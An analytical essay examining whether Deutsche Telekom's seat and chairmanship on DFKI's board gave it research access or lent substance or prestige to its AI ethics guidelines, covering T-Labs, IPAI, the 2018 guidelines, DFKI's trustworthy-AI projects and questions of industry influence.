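A delegate hears about DFKI's plans for new laboratories and research strategies before most outsiders do, and can discuss them with its managers. Ferri Abolhassan, who chaired the board from 2022 to 2025, called for more exchange between science and industry in *We need a trustworthy AI*, a DFKI interview from late 2022.

He also talked about AI in customer service, which he ran at Telekom at the time. His examples were chatbots that answer around the clock and software that suggests solutions to employees during calls. He did not mention a joint project with DFKI, though one would have made sense because DFKI has a department for speech and language.

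The share could also help Telekom recruit. DFKI employs hundreds of student assistants, and more than 170 of its staff have become professors, according to DFKI. A company that gets to know such people early may hire them or work with them later. But a board delegate mostly meets managers and other delegates. Telekom's engineers would get to know DFKI's students much better by working on a project with them.

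Early knowledge is also worth less when competitors have it. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel, SAP, Accenture and the retailer Schwarz Group have delegates on DFKI's current board.

Google also funded four new projects at DFKI in May 2024, on topics including sovereign cloud and large clusters of AI chips (Gob, *AI for the Cloud*, 2024). A sovereign cloud is a computing service designed to keep data under the customer's own legal and technical control. T-Systems sells such services, and its chief executive, Abolhassan, was DFKI's chairman at the time. Google's funding is therefore good evidence that the chairmanship did not give Telekom exclusive access even to a subject close to T-Systems' business.

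### Telekom's other sources of research

Telekom's closest academic partner is TU Berlin, with which it runs T-Labs. T-Labs (2025) lists eight team members, five of them professors. Telekom also funds endowed chairs at other universities. These arrangements give it daily contact with researchers, whereas a seat on DFKI's board brings only occasional meetings.

T-Labs' *Research Cooperation* lists eight "selected partners": TU Berlin, RWTH Aachen, the technical universities of Munich and Dresden, the University of Luxembourg, Northeastern University in the United States, Ben-Gurion University in Israel and CODE, a private university in Berlin. DFKI is missing, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all eight are universities and the list is only a selection. It also omits universities in Budapest and Vienna that T-Labs elsewhere counts among its major partners.

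T-Labs manages all of Telekom's joint research with outside organizations, so a project with DFKI should normally pass through it. A separate "Magenta Campus" team handles cooperation with universities and invites students to apply. T-Labs has moved from spoken dialogue to network research, so it now has less in common with DFKI.

In September 2025, Telekom's T-Labs reported on a working week in Berlin about Open RAN, an approach to building mobile networks from interchangeable parts. It took place in the Lanolinfabrik, a former factory where DFKI has its Berlin office. Sharing a building makes chance conversations more likely, but it isn't evidence of joint research.

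Telekom's German subsidiary has also joined IPAI, an AI innovation platform in Heilbronn with more than 70 member companies and institutions. Kühn writes in *Together towards the future* that the purpose is to bring AI into the everyday work of companies and public administrations. IPAI is planning a 30-hectare campus with test laboratories, data centres and room for more than 5,000 people.

This overlaps heavily with the transfer work that Abolhassan wanted DFKI to expand, so Telekom may have joined IPAI because DFKI did not give it enough of that work. A simpler explanation is that Telekom sells AI and network services to businesses, and IPAI's members are potential customers. Large companies join many such networks, so the membership doesn't show that Telekom was dissatisfied with DFKI.

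Telekom deals directly with technology companies for its largest AI investments. *We want to help Germany protect and defend itself* (Abolhassan, 2026) discusses an AI data centre in Munich that Telekom built with NVIDIA for around one billion euros. DFKI's total output in 2025 was less than a tenth of that sum. NVIDIA is also a DFKI shareholder, but Telekom hardly needed that connection to reach the best-known maker of AI chips.

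The picture is similar for consumer products, though the evidence is thin. TelcoTitans' *Deutsche Telekom’s Abrahamson keeps firm hand on AI ‘fire hose’*, an interview about Telekom's AI work, lists Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic in its index of organisations, but not DFKI. The index is little evidence of where the underlying research came from. Still, a chatbot for millions of customers needs a finished language model and the computers to run it, and a research centre is not the obvious supplier.

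Hires, patents, licences and products would be better evidence of access than any list of partners. The only known evidence of this kind is the joint patent application of 2010 and Sebastian Möller's later move to DFKI, and both go back to the old speech research. Finding out whether there are more recent cases would require searching the patent registers for joint applications and tracing the later careers of DFKI's staff.

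### Who wrote Telekom's AI guidelines?

Telekom's public commitment to trustworthy AI is based on nine rules published in its *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI*. The document dates from 19 May 2018, three years before Abolhassan joined DFKI's board. Marie von der Groeben and Stefan Kohn of Telekom signed the foreword, and Maike Scholz edited the text.

Some of the rules are concrete. Telekom promises to name a person responsible for every AI system, to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine, and to be able to switch any system off at any time. Others are much harder to check, such as the promise that its AI enriches customers' lives. Telekom explicitly excluded the effects of AI on its own jobs from the guidelines.

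The digital ethics policy started in Telekom's compliance department, which makes sure the company follows the law and its own rules. According to Deutsche Telekom's *We need a digital ethics policy*, chief compliance officer Manuela Mackert and her team asked every unit that used or developed AI to help write it. T-Labs and T-Systems took part. In April 2018 Telekom presented a version to an outside panel that included a start-up founder, a museum director, a school pupil, a science-fiction author and a federal minister.

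Telekom says it also consulted Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Stanford University, OpenAI, the Allen Institute (an American AI research institute) and the Partnership on AI, an industry body that develops good practice. It doesn't name DFKI, but it mentions discussions with unnamed experts and institutions in Germany, which may have included DFKI. Still, Telekom already owned part of DFKI, and it would be odd to list eight American contacts and leave out DFKI if it had made a real contribution.

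Mackert's own account supports this. In Ethisphere's *Deutsche Telekom*, a profile in a business-ethics magazine, she recalls that the relevant expertise was still concentrated in the big American technology companies. She visited several of their data centres and asked the engineers about failures and risks. Google and Microsoft were also DFKI shareholders, but Mackert evidently approached them directly.

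One of her examples is related to Telekom's old research with DFKI. Before Telekom released its Magenta voice assistant, the developers found that it responded better to men than to women or children. According to the profile, lessons from the American companies helped them fix the problem. The joint work on guessing a caller's age and sex might have helped too, but nothing in Mackert's account suggests that anyone at Telekom went back to it.

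The guidelines have barely changed since. Telekom last edited them on 24 April 2026, but the English text of the first eight rules matches an earlier edition, apparently from October 2018. The 2026 foreword still includes the claim that "only weak artificial intelligence is available", with chess programs as an example. An editor who had just consulted DFKI's researchers would be unlikely to have left that sentence in. Abolhassan's three years as chairman therefore had no visible effect on the text.

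### How Telekom applies them

DFKI could still have helped Telekom put the rules into practice. Technical help would matter most here, because some of the promises are very demanding. Telekom describes its AI solutions as transparent, auditable, fair and fully documented. But in *More than technology*, Frank Wisselink (2025), a product manager for AI at Telekom's T-Systems, concedes that many AI models are black boxes whose decisions are hard to understand.

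Mackert added ethical questions to the privacy and security assessment that new products already had to pass, rather than set up a separate ethics committee, which she feared would slow product development. Projects that meet the requirements can earn an internal seal of approval. Telekom also built a tool that tests AI systems for bias and for compliance with the guidelines. It used the tool internally first and then offered it to suppliers.

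By October 2025 Telekom had a standard procedure, the Digital Ethics Assessment. Wisselink reports that all of Telekom's AI systems must go through it and that the company records and reviews every AI use centrally. The management consultancy Detecon says it helped develop Telekom's digital ethics framework. Software developers also have a guide with methods and tips. Deutsche Telekom's *What this means for our employees* describes this guide as voluntary, although the guidelines themselves are binding.

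In October 2022, Telekom's management and its works council, which represents the employees, issued a manifesto setting out first principles for introducing AI systems in the company. The manifesto supplements the 2018 guidelines and came shortly before Abolhassan's election at DFKI.

Neither Mackert nor Wisselink mentions DFKI when describing how Telekom applies the rules, though both had reason to, since an outside research centre would make the checks more credible. Telekom probably developed the checks with its own staff and consultants. A DFKI researcher may have advised informally, but that would be a small contribution.

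Wisselink also claims that Telekom had implemented almost all of the European Commission's principles for trustworthy AI by 2018. But the Commission's expert group published its first draft in December of that year, seven months after Telekom's guidelines, so the guidelines can't have been based on it. Telekom and the expert group more likely drew on ideas that were already common, which is also the simplest explanation for any similarity between Telekom's language and DFKI's.

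### What DFKI does on trustworthy AI

DFKI's own work on trustworthy AI is mainly about testing and proof. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes several projects, the most practical of which is DFKI's part in MISSION KI, an initiative of the federal digital ministry. The aim is to turn vague qualities such as transparency and non-discrimination into things an inspector can measure. DFKI is building one platform that advises developers while they design a system and another with tools for testing it. It plans to try the methods on five medical applications.

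Another project, VeryHuman, deals with robots that walk like people. An AI model normally learns from many examples, but a humanoid robot can't practise millions of steps without wearing out or hurting someone. The researchers therefore combine simulation with a mathematical model of walking, which they hope to use to prove that the robot will stay stable. Such a proof would be a much stronger guarantee than a good test result, provided the model matches the real robot.

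DFKI also has a centre for trusted AI, CERTAIN, which opened with a celebration on 19 September 2023, as Leonhard announced in *CERTAIN* (2023). Its researchers look for ways to guarantee how an AI system will behave, such as building safeguards into the model from the start. They also work on test tools, methods for showing how a model reaches its results, and ways to feed human corrections back into training. The European Regional Development Fund and the Saarland economics ministry fund the underlying project, according to CERTAIN's *Who we are*.

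Telekom could use much of this. A method for explaining a model's decisions, for example, would help it keep its promise of transparency. But DFKI does not mention Telekom in its overview of these projects, and it is unclear whether Telekom is one of CERTAIN's partners. One probable link is Christian Müller, a member of CERTAIN's executive board, who is very likely the DFKI researcher of that name who worked with T-Systems on recognising a speaker's age. That work ended more than ten years before CERTAIN opened, and at CERTAIN he works on safety in areas such as autonomous driving.

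DFKI is also a member of the European Trustworthy AI Association, according to its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register. The association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) describes it as a non-profit, founded in Brussels in September 2025, that gives engineers free methods and software for building reliable AI. It started with more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools from a French research programme. Six mostly French organisations, including the aerospace companies Safran and Thales, led the preparations. Telekom was not one of the six, and whether it has since joined the association is unconfirmed.

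Membership in the same association would be weak evidence that Telekom and DFKI influence each other. DFKI lists 65 memberships in the register, including one in the association behind the Japanese garden in Kaiserslautern.

### Substance or prestige?

The tie may have given Telekom's commitments some technical substance. The best argument for this is that Telekom had made promises that were technically hard to keep, DFKI was developing ways to test such promises, and a Telekom executive spoke regularly with DFKI's management for three years. The argument would be much stronger with even one known case of DFKI testing a Telekom system or supplying a method for Telekom's ethics assessment, but there is none.

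There is more evidence that the tie lent Telekom prestige. In the 2022 interview, Abolhassan presented Telekom's guidelines as an example of how to develop AI ethically, and DFKI published the interview on its website under a headline about trustworthy AI. The interviewer did not ask how Telekom checks that it follows the guidelines.

His biographies use the role similarly. Deutsche Telekom's *Ferri Abolhassan* puts the DFKI chairmanship first among his honorary positions. A later version from T-Systems lists him as an ordinary member of the board but still puts DFKI first, ahead of the German Academy of Science and Engineering and the industry association Bitkom. A 2026 speaker biography for DIGITAL X, Telekom's business event, calls him a "recognized AI thought leader" and mentions his contribution to DFKI soon afterwards. T-Systems sells AI services, so a chief executive with a respected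 research centre on his CV is commercially useful.

But this prestige belongs mostly to Abolhassan. The guidelines were the obvious place for Telekom to use DFKI's name to support its ethical claims, but there it cites its membership of the Partnership on AI and its place among the "World's most ethical companies 2018" instead. Wisselink's article doesn't use DFKI's name this way either, though Abolhassan was still DFKI's chairman when it was written. Telekom seems to have built whatever reputation it has for AI ethics largely without DFKI.

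### Is industry too influential at DFKI?

DFKI develops tests for AI while AI companies sit on its board, which creates a possible conflict of interest. It might hesitate to publish a test that one of its owners would fail. Brief searches found no published criticism of industry influence on DFKI, possibly because few people outside Germany's research community pay attention to its ownership.

DFKI describes itself in the lobby register as the world's largest independent research centre for AI. This overstates its independence, since company delegates make up most of its board, although public bodies pay for most of the research. DFKI also declares that it lobbies only in its own interest, not for clients. If accurate, this rules out paid lobbying for Telekom or anyone else, but not influence over what DFKI studies.

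Google's project funding and Intel's donation are more worrying than Telekom's single seat on the board because they are more direct ways to influence what DFKI works on. Telekom made no donation in 2025 large enough to require DFKI to name it as a donor in the register. How much Telekom pays DFKI for contract research, if anything, is not public.
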